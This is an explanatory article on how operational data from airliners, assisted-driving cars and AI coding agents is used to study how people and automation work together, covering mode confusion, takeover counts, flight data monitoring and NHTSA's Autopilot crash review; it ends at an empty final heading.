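# Using operational data from autonomous systems to monitor how people and automation work together

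## What automated systems record about the people who use them

Operational data are the records a machine makes in real use: its mode, its alerts, its actions and the inputs people give it. Airliners have carried flight recorders for decades. Cars that steer themselves, driverless taxis, insulin pumps that adjust their own dose and AI agents that write software now keep similar records. Many send these records to their makers as telemetry, during or soon after use.

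Manufacturers collect much of this data to find faults in the machine, but it is also relevant to human-system performance, which means how well a person and an automated system do a task together. A flight can go wrong even when the autopilot works as intended and the pilot is competent. For example, the pilot may believe the aircraft is holding its altitude when the autopilot has begun a descent. Specialists call this mode confusion, a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing or will do next. A search for failed components will not find it because no component has failed.

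### The kinds of record

The relevant records cover system mode, alerts, control transitions, human inputs, sensor images and outcomes. Cars with partial driving automation (SAE Level 2) are a good example. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to act.

A driver assistance system can be switched on without helping to control the car. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rule for approving these systems, a system that the driver has switched on can be active (helping to control the car), passive (within its limits and ready, but producing no control output) or inactive (outside its limits, or blocked for another reason).

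Alerts include warnings and requests to the driver, ideally recorded with the driver's response time. A control transition occurs when control passes between person and machine. An intervention is any act by which a person corrects, stops or overrides the automation. A takeover is an intervention in which the person assumes control. A disengagement is the end of automated control, whether the person or the system initiates it. Human inputs include pedal presses, steering force and button presses or, with a coding agent, prompts and edits. Cameras add images of the road and the cabin. Outcomes include collisions, blood glucose readings and programs that do not run.

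*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 204.9 hours of everyday driving by 173 drivers whose cars carried a small recording device on the windscreen. The device stored speed, steering, pedals and automation mode 100 times a second, and road and cabin video at 20 frames a second. It also stored, 20 times a second, the output of a driver monitoring system, which is software that estimates whether the driver is attentive. That output is a proxy measure, meaning something recordable that is used in place of something no instrument can record. A camera can record where the driver's eyes point, but not whether the driver has noticed a lorry ahead.

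Few machines store this much. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises UN guidance on data storage for automated cars, which calls for time-stamped records of events such as activation and deactivation, and for continuous measurements only around triggers such as collisions. Such a log is small enough to keep for every trip, but it contains little about what happens between events.

Some gaps come from decisions that designers made for other reasons. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), airliners record the autopilot's mode but may not record the button presses that command it. An analyst may then be unable to tell whether the pilot or the autopilot initiated a mode change, and will miss cases where a pilot presses a button and wonders why nothing happens. Changing flight-critical software after certification is expensive, so designers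 have to decide early what to record. Privacy concerns limit the record further. Pilots and controllers have reason to fear data that could lead to their dismissal, according to the National Academies' *In-Time Aviation Safety Management* (2018). To encourage people to submit safety information voluntarily, the US Congress has allowed the aviation regulator to withhold it from public disclosure.

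### From a brake pedal to a finding

When the car ahead slows and the gap closes, a driver on a main road with the assistance engaged may brake. The raw data record this as columns of numbers, in which the brake signal changes at one instant and the automation flag changes from engaged to disengaged at another.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, turned signals like these, sampled at up to 100 times a second, into 16,446 time-stamped takeovers by 364 drivers. Their software looked for each change from engaged to disengaged. To remove false changes, it required the system to stay in each state for a minimum time and bridged gaps of less than a second. Among takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the logged disengagement in 65.6% of cases. Although the median lead was only 0.08 seconds, an analyst who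 had just the disengagement time could easily conclude, wrongly, that the system disengaged first and the driver then reacted.

Someone still has to interpret each time-stamped event. In about 60% of the takeovers, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for a light or sign, which are ordinary reasons to take over. Reviewers watched the video and kept 6,206 events in which the car was just holding its lane or following traffic. This sorting involves judgement. When members of the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, the new labels matched the first ones 79.4% of the time.

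Calculating a rate requires knowing the exposure, which is the amount of use over which the events occurred. Wang and Zhou kept twenty seconds of data around each takeover, and they acknowledge that absolute probabilities would require continuous driving records. The BATON collection has continuous records, with 1,793 takeovers in 162.1 hours, or about 11 an hour. But those hours include manual driving, when a takeover is impossible. In the larger collection, only about two fifths of recorded time was assisted driving with the vehicle moving. If the same share holds for the 162.1 hours, the rate is closer to 28 takeovers per hour of assisted driving.

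Identifying a trend requires recording the same measure over time. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the IIHS, a US road-safety institute, describes a month with 14 drivers who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. From the first week to the fourth, the system's initial reminders to pay attention rose by 26% per 1,000 miles, while warnings that escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how to satisfy the system's check, but around the alerts they were looking away and taking both hands off the wheel more often as the weeks went on. The fall in escalations alone would have made them look more attentive.

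Wang and Zhou measured time-to-collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of these, time-to-collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. So the danger often keeps growing briefly after the driver takes over. The clips don't show whether leaving the assistance on would have been better or worse. Crash reports could not have provided the 78.5% figure because they leave out takeovers that ended well.

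### What the older methods see

Before machines recorded how people used them, knowledge of how people and automation work together came mainly from investigators, volunteers who filed reports, and experimenters. All three sources are still used, and operational data capture some of what each one misses.

| Method | What it sees best | What it misses | When it notices a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
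| Accident investigation | One event in depth | Ordinary use, and the times people coped | After serious harm or a near miss |
| Incident reports | What the person thought was happening | Events nobody noticed or chose to report | Once someone writes it up |
| Surveys and interviews | Beliefs, trust and reasons | Lapses of which people were unaware | When somebody thinks to ask |
| Simulator and laboratory studies | Responses to a known, repeatable fault | Long habit and real stakes | Possibly before release, for faults the experimenter imagined |
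| Operational data | Timing and frequency across ordinary use | Intent, belief, and anything without a sensor | During use, or weeks to months later |

Incident reports complement machine records because a pilot can explain confusion that left no trace in the data. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, received more than 106,000 reports in 2023. But these reports depend on someone being in a position to notice a problem, and the National Academies warn that automation and remote piloting may move people away from where they could see one.

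In simulator studies, by contrast, the experimenter decides when the trouble starts, usually by having the car ask the driver to take over, and can time every response from that moment. On real roads, drivers often take over without being asked. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) cites earlier work that found these takeovers to be more common than requested ones, but notes that most studies examine requested takeovers.

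Surveys are poor at detecting missed problems because the people who miss a problem do not know that they missed it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an AI coding agent that sometimes produced code with a planted defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 when they resolved the defect and 3.49 when they did not. Self-report therefore has some value, but a survey of confidence alone would have missed most of the failures.

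### Why an intervention rate cannot stand alone

The most tempting number in operational data is how often people step in. It is easy to count, and a falling rate looks like progress. A simple identity shows the trouble:

R = N × d + U

The number of interventions per hour is R = N × d + U, where N is the number of situations per hour that need an intervention, d is the share of those that the person catches, and U is the number of needless interventions per hour. When U is zero, R is 5 if ten situations an hour need an intervention and the person catches half of them. R is also 5 if five situations need one and the person catches them all. The number of uncaught problems, N × (1 − d), is five an hour in the first case and zero in the second. R can fall because the machine improved, because the person stopped paying attention, or because a nervous user relaxed.

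In real tests, people usually know little about the right-hand side. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a research van that drove in German traffic for 378 minutes using open-source self-driving software. The log recorded 30 interventions, or 4.76 an hour. An annotator reviewing the recordings judged six of them needless because the van had been operating safely and legally. That puts U at about 0.95 an hour and N × d at about 3.8. N would be about 3.8 if the safety drivers caught everything and about 7.6 if they caught half, but the log would contain the same 30 entries in either case. The drivers would have noticed a collision, but they might not have noticed the van running a red light at an empty junction.

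Even classifying an intervention as "needless" can require judgment. Seegert and colleagues used a separate category for cases in which the software misbehaved but would probably have recovered unaided. An analyst can place those under N or under U, and either choice is defensible. Such cases are hard to classify because an intervention removes the evidence of whether it was necessary. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats the outcome of such an episode as unobserved. Suppose that of n episodes, k end badly and m end in an intervention with the outcome unresolved. Without interventions, the share of bad outcomes would lie between k/n and (k + m)/n. With 100 trips, two bad endings and ten interventions, the range is 2% to 12%. Reviewers can narrow it by ruling that some interventions were unnecessary, but only if they can justify their account of what would have happened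 without them.

One remedy is to count situations separately from interventions. In *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), the US motoring organisation AAA had testers drive five cars through Los Angeles traffic and mark each notable event, whether or not they stepped in. They marked 533 events and intervened in 451, or 85%. This figure only approximates d, because testers could mark only what they noticed and some of the other 82 events may have needed no action. The count does show differences in N. On the same routes at the same times, cars that require hands on the wheel produced an event every 6.7 minutes on average, compared with every 20.1 minutes for cars that allow hands off. A comparison of intervention rates alone might have attributed this difference between the cars to their drivers.

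Measuring d properly requires knowing where the faults are, which in practice means planting them. Dissanayake and colleagues did this, and their participants resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects, so d was about 0.39. It ranged from 0.08 on one programming task to 0.75 on another, which suggests that d depends on both the person and the task, and that a single figure for "human oversight" would mean little. Planting faults in cars on public roads is much harder to defend, so analysts there have to rely on a second signal, such as where the driver was looking or how small the gap became before anyone braked.

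### Early indicators, harm counts and timing

Operators can count injuries, crashes and other harm, or track early indicators that should change before harm does, such as unanswered alerts and late takeovers. Safety engineers call an early indicator a safety performance indicator when it has a threshold tied to a safety claim. UC Davis' *Human-Centered Safety Metrics for Autonomous Trucks* proposes measuring takeover success rates and the frequency of unacknowledged alerts, along with interviews about trust and workload, which vehicle logs could not replace.

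UN Regulation No 171 requires manufacturers to notify the authority of any collision they learn of that caused an injury needing medical attention or set off an airbag, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. At least once a year, they must also report how often the car responded to an unavailable driver and how often the system switched itself off, with the related hours or distance. The regulation defines driver override but does not include a count of overrides in the minimum yearly report, so an authority could receive a complete report without learning how often drivers had to correct the car.

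Harm counts are hard to dispute, but serious harm is rare, and a programme may never drive enough miles to support a safety claim on mileage alone. Early indicators accumulate faster, but using them assumes that they track harm. The Autopilot escalations fell while attention got worse, so that assumption needs checking for each measure.

When to analyse the data is a separate choice. A car's attention check works during use and can act within seconds, but it has only the data so far and can respond only to conditions that its designers defined in advance. Analysts who work afterwards can draw on more sources and can use what happened next to interpret what came before. Wang and colleagues tested how much this hindsight helps models detect takeovers from the signals that cars now record. The models could detect the onset of a takeover when they had access to the driver's inputs. When the researchers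 withheld those inputs and cut the data off before the takeover began, every model did barely better than a guess based on how common takeovers are.

Airlines mostly analyze flight data after the flight. Their analysts set upper and lower limits on quantities such as approach speed and count the flights that go outside them. This method suits hazards that someone has already described, but there are no agreed limits for detecting a pilot's confusion.

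## Airline flight data: finding pilots' confusion about the autopilot

Serious airline accidents are too rare to show how pilots and autopilots work together on routine flights. *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System* (Prinzel, Krois and colleagues) reports that US scheduled airlines had seven major accidents from 2010 to 2021, while flying an average of 17.6 million hours a year. That is about one accident for every 30 million hours. To learn from routine flights, airlines analyse recordings of them. This is called flight data monitoring, or flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) in the US.

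British Airways and TAP Air Portugal pioneered the practice in the early 1960s, but it spread slowly. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004), about 25 airlines had something like a programme in 1993, and about 70 had full programmes by September 2002. From January 2005, an international standard required one for commercial aircraft with a takeoff weight above 27,000 kilograms. In 2004, programmes were still voluntary for US airlines.

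### From the recorder to the analyst

Most programmes use a quick-access recorder, which stores hundreds or thousands of parameters, such as airspeed, altitude and flap position. Airline staff retrieve the data during routine stops. *Data-Driven Safety* (Oza and Stephens, 2021) reports that a modern jet records nearly a gigabyte per flight, so software has to screen the data before people look at it.

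That software mainly searches for exceedances, which are recorded values outside the limits the airline has set. One rule might flag any aircraft flying too fast at 1,000 feet on its landing approach. Others cover steep banking after takeoff, flaps extended at too high a speed, and descents that stray from the radio beam leading down to the runway. Each rule typically uses only a few variables, so the result is easy to check.

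An analyst reviews the flagged flights using plots and other displays, and safety managers decide whether to change training, procedures or maintenance. A single fast approach may mean little, but a cluster of them at one airport or on one aircraft type probably has a shared cause. Members of a National Academies committee knew of cases in which exceedances led back to particular flight instructors, presumably because their students had picked up the same habits.

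The limits also need reviewing. Oza and Stephens, who work on aviation safety at NASA, point out that a limit that suited an airline's operations when analysts set it may no longer do so.

### Why the rules miss the confusion

An exceedance rule checks the aircraft's behaviour against a fixed limit. It can miss mode confusion because a pilot can be wrong about what the aircraft is doing while it stays within every limit, and no recorder stores what the pilot expected.

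*Analysis of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Data Using Model-Based Activity Tracking* (Callantine, 2001) describes a crew that wanted to descend faster while the autopilot was in a mode that follows a computed descent path. The crew extended the airbrakes, which are panels that add drag, and expected the aircraft to descend more steeply. Instead, the automation kept the aircraft on the computed path and advanced the throttles to maintain speed against the extra drag. Because the path and speed both stayed correct, an analyst who checked only whether they exceeded set limits would have no reason to examine the flight.

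In other cases the rules detect the result but do not make the cause clear. Callantine gives an example from a NASA flight simulator. A controller cleared the crew for an arrival route and told them to expect, but not yet fly, the segment that would take them to the runway. The correct technique was to load that segment into the flight computer and leave a gap before it, so that the aircraft could not turn onto it automatically. If the crew closed the gap early and the clearance came late, they had to switch the autopilot to hold the aircraft's heading. One crew did not make the switch, and the aircraft turned without permission. An experienced analyst would almost certainly notice that turn on a plot, but might need a long investigation to trace it to a route entry made several minutes earlier.

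Pilots' own reports suggest that the rules could miss many cases of confusion. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examined 558 reports mentioning automation that airline crews sent to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System in 2012. In 234 of them, pilots described the automation doing something they had not expected. In 149 of those cases (64%), the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. Most of the others involved a mode change, a failed component, data vanishing from a display or an unexpected movement of the controls, so a rule about speed or flight path would have had nothing to flag. Such a rule might also have missed many of the 149, because an aircraft can turn gently towards the wrong waypoint, against the air traffic controller's instructions, while otherwise flying normally.

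### Attempts to detect confusion directly

In *Identifying Mode Confusion in Recorded Aircraft Data*, Thomas, Kwon and Landry (2015) deliberately confused pilots in a flight simulator at Purdue University to find a recordable sign of confusion. Participants who did not know the details of the experiment flew three instrument approaches, which forced them to use the automation to reach the descent beam from above. When the automation's goal differed from their own, the pilots made control inputs that opposed it.

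This is a promising sign because airliners already record control inputs and autopilot modes. However, Thomas and colleagues concluded that a general marker would need more experiments. One might be hard to find because pilots sometimes oppose the automation for good reasons, such as avoiding another aircraft. A confused pilot may also wait and watch for a while, which leaves no opposing input to detect.

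Yan (2014), in *Identifying Opportunities of Tracking Major Human Factors Risks through Flight Data Monitoring*, considered how airlines could look for such signs within their existing programmes. Yan reviewed 267 accident and incident reports and interviewed people in the industry to identify the human risks most worth tracking. The thesis proposed that airlines could define new events for the daily software to flag, including an "automation mode confusion event", or occasionally study a single human-factors question. Yan recommended the mode confusion event especially for new aircraft types such as the Boeing 787, whose pilots were adjusting to an unfamiliar cockpit.

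This approach is appealing because an airline would not need a new recorder or department. But any such event would be a proxy for confusion, so the airline would have to check it against flights on which it knew what the pilots had believed. Otherwise, a rising count of events could mean more confusion or just more pilots with a harmless habit that matches the rule.

The most detailed attempt to get closer to the pilot's intentions is NASA's Crew Activity Tracking System, or CATS. Instead of setting a limit for the aircraft, its developers built a model of what a competent crew would do in each situation. The software works in three steps:

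1. It combines the aircraft's state with the controller's instructions to produce a list of true or false statements, such as "the selected altitude matches the clearance".
2. It uses these statements to predict which actions the crew should take now. Each action in the model has conditions attached, and the software predicts the action when all of them are true.
3. It compares the recorded actions with the predictions. If an action does not match, the software waits for more data and checks whether the action was part of another acceptable method.

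*Detecting and Simulating Pilot Errors for Safety Enhancement* (Callantine, 2003) explains how CATS distinguishes types of pilot error. CATS reports a possible omission if the crew does not take a needed action before a timer runs out, and an error of commission if an action does not fit any acceptable method. It has a separate label for the right action with the wrong value, such as dialling in an incorrect altitude.

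*Activity Tracking for Pilot Error Detection from Flight Data* (Callantine, 2002) used recordings from a Boeing 757 that NASA flew for research. In one example, the aircraft was level at 12,000 feet when the controller cleared it to climb to 16,000. CATS predicted that a pilot would dial 16,000 into the autopilot panel. Instead, a pilot pressed the button for vertical navigation, a mode that flies a computed climb. That mode does not engage until the crew has set a new altitude, so the aircraft stayed level. CATS flagged the button press as an error after checking that the mode had not engaged.

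One pilot then began to turn the altitude knob, and somebody pressed the vertical navigation button again before the setting was complete. CATS flagged that press too. The crew then pressed the button for a simpler climb mode twice, and that mode engaged. CATS accepted both presses as an alternative way to start the climb. Once the aircraft was climbing, the crew pressed the vertical navigation button a third time, and vertical navigation engaged.

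The episode was harmless, and an exceedance rule would not have flagged it. Many airline recordings would also have missed most of it, since they may not include button presses. CATS reconstructed the sequence in detail, but this does not show that anyone was confused. A pilot may have forgotten that the altitude must come first, or one pilot may have been quicker than the other. The crew was also on a test flight, where strict airline procedures did not apply, so the "errors" were departures from a model that Callantine applied afterwards.

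CATS also requires data that airlines seldom have in usable form. In the Boeing 757 test, the controllers' instructions came from observations in the cockpit, and the recording did not include what the pilots typed into the flight computer. Callantine expected that controllers would increasingly send clearances as digital messages, which a recorder could store. But the National Academies committee wrote in 2024 that matching voice radio to flight data still took so much work that analysts did it only in special situations.

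The missing instructions matter because, without them, software would have trouble distinguishing a mistaken entry from a correct response to a new clearance. Trippe and Mauro could identify what set off the surprise in 213 of their 234 cases. In 140 of these it was a pilot's action, and in 73 of those 140 the pilots were trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control.

To build the model, an airline would also have to state the conditions in which every step of every procedure is preferred, and keep those statements consistent with what it teaches. Callantine sees a benefit in this, since gaps in the model would reveal gaps in the training manuals, but it is still a lot to ask of a safety department compared with setting a speed limit.

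### Searching for flights that look unusual

Other NASA researchers did not need such a model because their software learned normal behaviour from the flight data. Their sequenceMiner algorithm, from 2008, treated each landing as a long string of switch presses. It grouped similar strings together and picked out the flights that fitted their group poorly. It could also list which presses were missing or unexpected, so an expert would know where to look.

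The researchers applied the method to about 2,200 landings by the same model of aircraft at the same location, and a Boeing 747 pilot reviewed the 13 most unusual flights. Five contained bad data, three were normal and five had anomalies that mattered for safety. In one of the last five, which the National Academies also describe, a pilot pressed the autopilot switch many times about 16 minutes before landing, again at 4 minutes and again at 1 minute. The reviewer judged this to be mode confusion.

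This discovery came from a recording of an ordinary flight, and no existing rule would have flagged it. But it is a single case, and the reviewer inferred the confusion from the pattern of presses. Flights outside the top 13 may also have contained confusion that left a less dramatic pattern. The search therefore provided an example of mode confusion but no estimate of how common it is.

NASA's later work mostly uses continuous measurements, such as speed and pitch, instead of switch presses. Oza and Stephens describe a procedure in which software finds statistically unusual flights, analysts set aside the known problems, and experts sort the rest into new hazards and false alarms. False alarms can be numerous when real events are rare. Because experts' time is expensive, the software selects for them to label only the flights that will most help it learn to tell new hazards from false alarms.

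In the latest study, *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (2026), Akbari Asanjan, Memarzadeh and colleagues used recordings of 16,000 airline flights, each covering 160 seconds of the final approach. Their method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then rebuilds them. A network that has learned to rebuild normal approaches should rebuild an abnormal one poorly, so a large error is a reason to flag the flight. They also added a step that converts the inputs into waves of many frequencies, which helps the network learn abrupt changes.

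Experts had already labelled three kinds of anomaly in the data, so the team could measure how many the software found. For each kind, the table gives the version of the software that found the most anomalies on average over ten runs.

| Anomaly | Share of anomalies found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Late extension of the flaps | 85% | 59% |
| Deviation from the approach path | 31% | 59% |
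| Abnormal speed | 9% | 54% |

The added step greatly improved the detection of late flaps, of which the basic autoencoder had found only 54%. But the network missed nine out of ten speed anomalies, so it cannot replace a simple check against a speed limit. Mode confusion was not among the labelled anomalies, so these results do not show how well the method would detect it. The method may detect it poorly, because the network used ten series of sensor readings, such as the aircraft's position, orientation and speed and the positions of its control surfaces. It could detect a pilot's confusion only if that confusion changed those readings, whereas sequenceMiner analysed the button presses themselves.

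### What pilots' reports add

To test any of these detectors properly, researchers would need a set of flights on which they knew the pilots were confused. Pilots are best placed to identify these flights. In the 2012 reports, they explained what they had intended, what they had expected and, in many cases, what they later realised they had done.

A count of pilot errors would attribute 66% of the explained surprises to the crew, but pilots had acted without an outside prompt in only 28% of those cases. In the rest, they were responding to air traffic control, as in the 73 cases above, or dealing with an equipment problem. More than half of all the surprises came during arrival and approach, when crews are busy and controllers often change the plan. Trippe and Mauro therefore recommend changing air traffic procedures, as well as better training and displays that show where the aircraft is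 about to go.

However, the figure of 234 out of 558 doesn't measure how often automation surprises pilots, because the sample included only reports that mentioned automation, and nobody knows how many flights had surprises that crews didn't report. When an aircraft left its intended course, air traffic control noticed before the pilots in 63% of cases. If controllers had also missed those deviations, crews might not have reported some of them.

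Flight recordings cover routine flights whether or not anybody noticed a problem, but researchers could use them to measure how often mode confusion occurs only if someone found a reliable sign of it in the data. The obvious next step would be to match reports with recordings of the same flights, but this is difficult for outside researchers because NASA removes identifying details before releasing the reports.

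### From pooled evidence to a remedy

A single airline may see too few cases to recognise a pattern, or may not know whether its competitors have the same problem. US airlines therefore pool safety data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. Its members and contributors include most of the US aviation industry, and they work with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, and with pilots' and controllers' unions. According to the National Academies, pooling has helped the industry identify system-wide problems and agree on changes.

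One documented effort to develop a remedy for mode confusion from pooled evidence used incident reports instead of flight recordings. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, had identified mode confusion as a factor in several major accidents, and in late 2005 it set up a group to study the problem. The group collected 480 incident and accident reports and automation policies from 16 airlines, then examined 50 recent cases in detail. The team published the group's conclusions in *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008).

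In almost every case, the crew did not understand what the automation was doing or did not know how to correct it. Crews who switched to another level of automation often made things worse. The group compared these cases with the airlines' policies and found a weakness in the most common instruction to pilots, which was to use whichever level of automation best suited the situation. A pilot who does not understand the current mode would have trouble making that choice.

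To remedy this, the group proposed a simpler rule. If the aircraft does not follow the intended path or speed, the crew should immediately switch to a more direct form of control, and fly by hand if necessary. They can work out what went wrong once the aircraft is back where it should be. The group recommended that airlines write this rule into their policies and reinforce it in training.

In the 2012 reports, Trippe and Mauro could compare the automation in use before and after 200 surprises. Crews resorted to manual control in 45% of them and used some automation to recover in 55%, so Trippe and Mauro conclude that recovery need not mean flying by hand. This is compatible with the 2008 group's finding, since a more direct form of control can still be automatic. Of 72 surprises that occurred in the vertical navigation mode, crews dealt with 22% by changing to simpler settings on the autopilot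 panel, flew manually in 42%, and continued in the same mode in 32%. The 2008 group had also chosen cases in which every crew failed to regain the intended path promptly, so its sample could not show how often staying with the automation works.

Neither set of reports can show whether the advice made confusion less common. To find out, airlines would have to count episodes before and after they changed their policies, using a measure that did not depend on pilots' willingness to report. A marker in the recordings could provide that measure, which is a good reason to keep looking for one, even if it is imperfect.

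### Keeping the recordings from being used against pilots

Because pilots have reason to fear losing their jobs over the recordings, the international standard requires programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of the data. In the United States, airlines typically sign an agreement with the pilots' union. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, this agreement usually states that the company will not punish a pilot based on the recordings unless they show wilful misconduct or a serious violation of standard procedures.

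These protections were a condition for having the programmes. In 1993, the Foundation argued that the FAA should settle data protection before issuing guidance on monitoring. The FAA published that guidance in April 2004, once the legal protection for voluntarily submitted information was in force. ASIAS has also needed many years to build trust. The National Academies committee judged that, without clear rules about who will see the data and why, airlines and unions might refuse to share some of it or choose not to collect it.

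When flight data is anonymous, the people who find something odd may be unable to ask the pilots about it. The Foundation's 2004 plan for monitoring corporate jets is a strict example. An outside company would remove the identifying details and combine the data from many operators, and flight department managers would normally see only the combined results. Those results can show that a company's aircraft land faster than others of the same type. They are much less useful for identifying mode confusion, which depends on what the pilot believed, because a manager with anonymous data cannot find the pilot to ask.

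The sensitivity of the data and the lack of public data sets have also limited open research on better methods of analysis, according to the National Academies. NASA's researchers have run their analyses on the airlines' own computers so that the data never leave. This protects the pilots, but other researchers cannot easily repeat the work, and the public can rarely trace how a hazard found in the pooled recordings was fixed.

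An airline's own managers have less excuse for not acting on the data, but some committee members had seen organisations collect and analyse everything the rules required with no visible sign that this led to change. The committee suggests tracking how many reports pilots submit and how many changes the organisation makes in response. There is no correct number for either, but a programme that receives plenty of reports and makes almost no changes probably has a problem that more data will not solve.

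## Tesla Autopilot: crash logs and drivers who passed the attention check

The most detailed public investigation of how drivers use partial driving automation began with crashes, whereas airlines mostly study flights that ended safely. In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened an inquiry into eleven collisions in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

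By June 2022 the list had grown to sixteen collisions, and NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22002. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than a second before the first impact. An analyst who checked only the mode at the moment of impact could have classed some of these collisions as having happened under manual driving. NHTSA later requested data on every crash in which the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

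### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

NHTSA then reviewed 956 crashes that allegedly involved Autopilot and published the results in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Its investigators analyzed 446 of them in detail, using video from the car's cameras, data logs and event data recorders, which store data from the seconds around an impact. The other 510 came through a federal order that requires carmakers to report certain crashes. For these, the investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

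| Finding | Detailed analysis, Jan 2018 to Aug 2022 | Later analysis, Aug 2022 to Aug 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Excluded: other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: too little data | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
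| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Excluded: Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

The first three rows contain the 467 crashes on which NHTSA based its conclusions. Frontal crashes made up 32% of the crashes in the detailed analysis but 13% of those in the later one. Autopilot may have improved in the meantime, but NHTSA also learned of the two groups of crashes in different ways, so the drop is not good evidence of a trend.

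NHTSA would have had far fewer cases without records from the cars and from Tesla. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, lists owners' complaints to the agency for only 12 of the 467 crashes.

### Drivers who met the system's own test

For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed analysis, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before impact. The hazard would have been visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in 8. An attentive driver would therefore have had at least five seconds to react in 59 of the 109 crashes (54%). A car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers about 145 metres in five seconds.

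Few drivers used the time they had to react. In 135 incidents where the records showed the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78% did not steer or steered just as late. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

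An ordinary crash investigation can often establish that a driver braked late, but the logs also recorded what Autopilot's attention check had detected before the crash. The check relied heavily on sensing the driver's hands on the wheel. NHTSA had this data for eleven of the sixteen original collisions. In all eleven, the car had detected hands on the wheel shortly before impact, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before it. Most of these drivers were doing what the system required. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all during that period of Autopilot use.

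In a wider review, 37 of 43 detailed crash logs recorded hands on the wheel in the last second before the collision. This is weaker evidence because a startled driver may grab the wheel just before a crash. That explanation fits the eleven earlier cases less well.

So the attention check could work as designed and still fail to keep drivers attentive. In both the crash logs and the IIHS study of new Autopilot users, drivers who received few alerts were not necessarily paying attention.

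NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving. Some of them may instead have seen the hazard, expected Autopilot to brake and waited too long, which would produce the same log. NHTSA did consider drivers' expectations part of the problem. It criticised the name "Autopilot", and found that the system's ease of use and strong control of the car invited more confidence than rival systems did. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a camera that tracks the driver's eyes can detect someone looking at a phone but not someone who is watching the road and trusting the car too much.

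### When the steering stopped but the cruise control stayed on

The 111 accidental overrides are probably the clearest evidence of mode confusion in the investigation. Autosteer switches off when the driver turns the wheel with enough force, but the cruise control can stay on. A driver who nudges the wheel by accident may turn Autosteer off without feeling any change in speed. The car then drifts out of its lane and usually leaves the road.

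In these crashes, the log shows the driver applying force to the wheel, Autosteer turning off, the cruise control staying on and the car leaving its lane. In 43 of the 55 cases in the detailed analysis, the crash came less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer. These drivers' beliefs are easier to infer than a confused pilot's, because a car needs steering almost continuously. A driver who knew that Autosteer was off would normally start to steer.

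This inference can still be wrong, because a driver who had fallen asleep and slumped against the wheel would leave much the same record without having any belief about the mode. NHTSA wrote only that drivers "may have inadvertently or unknowingly" switched Autosteer off. It considered the key contributor to be the drivers' lack of engagement together with the system's design.

Accidental overrides can also distort other measures. Software that searches for changes from automated to manual steering would wrongly count each one as a takeover. The five-second reporting window in UN Regulation No 171 might miss some of the 12 crashes that did not come so quickly.

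Autopilot's design probably made these events more likely. It resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and switched Autosteer off if they persisted. The rival systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. A manufacturer could measure how common the confusion was by counting the times when Autosteer switched off, cruise control stayed on and nobody steered for the next two seconds. Most of these episodes would presumably end harmlessly, so they would not appear in an investigation based on crashes.

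### Testing the evidence

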